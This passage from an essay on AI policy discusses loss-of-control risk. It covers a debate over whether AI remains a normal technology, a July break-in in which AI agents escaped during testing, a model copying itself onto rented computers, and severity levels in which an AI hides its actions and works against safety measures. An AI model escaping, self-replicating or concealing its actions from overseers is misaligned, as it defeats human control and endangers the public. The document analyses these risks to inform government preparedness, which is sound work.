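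Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that people fail to imagine some disasters and that a clean record can mislead. But they deny that a very capable AI must become so powerful that people could not recover from its first serious failure. People decide what an AI is allowed to control, and they can limit it with audits, access restrictions and fail-safes even if alignment remains unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore spend money on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

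In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, which would not be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. Their dispute is therefore largely about what AI will be able to do, and how soon.

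AI's progress in mathematics doesn't settle the question. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but a proof gives an AI no control over a power grid. The July break-in is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. They could fairly answer that better security would have stopped the break-in and that Hugging Face recovered. But if the first serious failure killed everyone, recovery would be impossible, and resilience would help only by keeping the AI from winning.

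### Planning without a forecast

A government can prepare for an AI crisis without deciding which kind is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues suggest working out which capabilities it would need in many different crises. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can still ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the computers shut down.

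The analysis covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Three features vary within each kind, such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that planners don't prepare for several versions of the same event. This gives 28 scenarios to compare with 65 government capabilities. For each pair, a rater asks whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others.

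The team has rated only 13 of the capabilities so far, each at most twice, so the results are tentative. A government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of them, with no substitutes. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9^12).

The ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, so a government could start there before settling how likely a catastrophe is. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, mobilizing institutions fell sharply and containing AI systems already in use ranked first. Preparations that help in the most crises may therefore differ from those that would stop the worst ones.

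Mengesha and colleagues don't say when a government should act. A scale from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research group, might help. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels of severity for loss of control. At Level 3 there may be several warning signs at once, but people can still intervene. At Level 4 they start to lose that ability, and the AI may be hiding its actions or working against safety measures. The July break-in fits Level 3 because people could still shut the agents down, but it had also done some real harm, which IST associates with Level 4. Concealment also makes Level 4 hard to recognize, so officials could believe for too long that they were still at Level 3.

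*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals more directly with the possibility of a final failure. It separates cases where people could regain control, but with enormous losses, from cases where they couldn't regain it at all. Emergency plans are useless in the second kind, so people have to make such cases less likely beforehand. They could, for instance, build physical switches that let humans cut the power, or require a cryptographic key before an autonomous machine can operate.

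Even a successful shutdown could be a disaster, because people depend on the same networks and electricity as the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends protecting food and medicine supplies too, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that people can survive. He considers this politically easier than pausing AI, and it probably is, but it relies on people finding and closing enough of the routes that a much more intelligent opponent could use.

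Governments can also draft laws before they are ready to pass them, much as the IAEA had guidelines available when Chernobyl exploded. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants governments to license AI as they license aircraft and medicines, but he told AFP that it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make them act. Amodei has asked for a law requiring risk assessments and independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Having a draft ready can save months after an accident that people survive, but a law to prevent an accident that nobody survives has to take effect beforehand, while officials can still argue about whether the danger is real.
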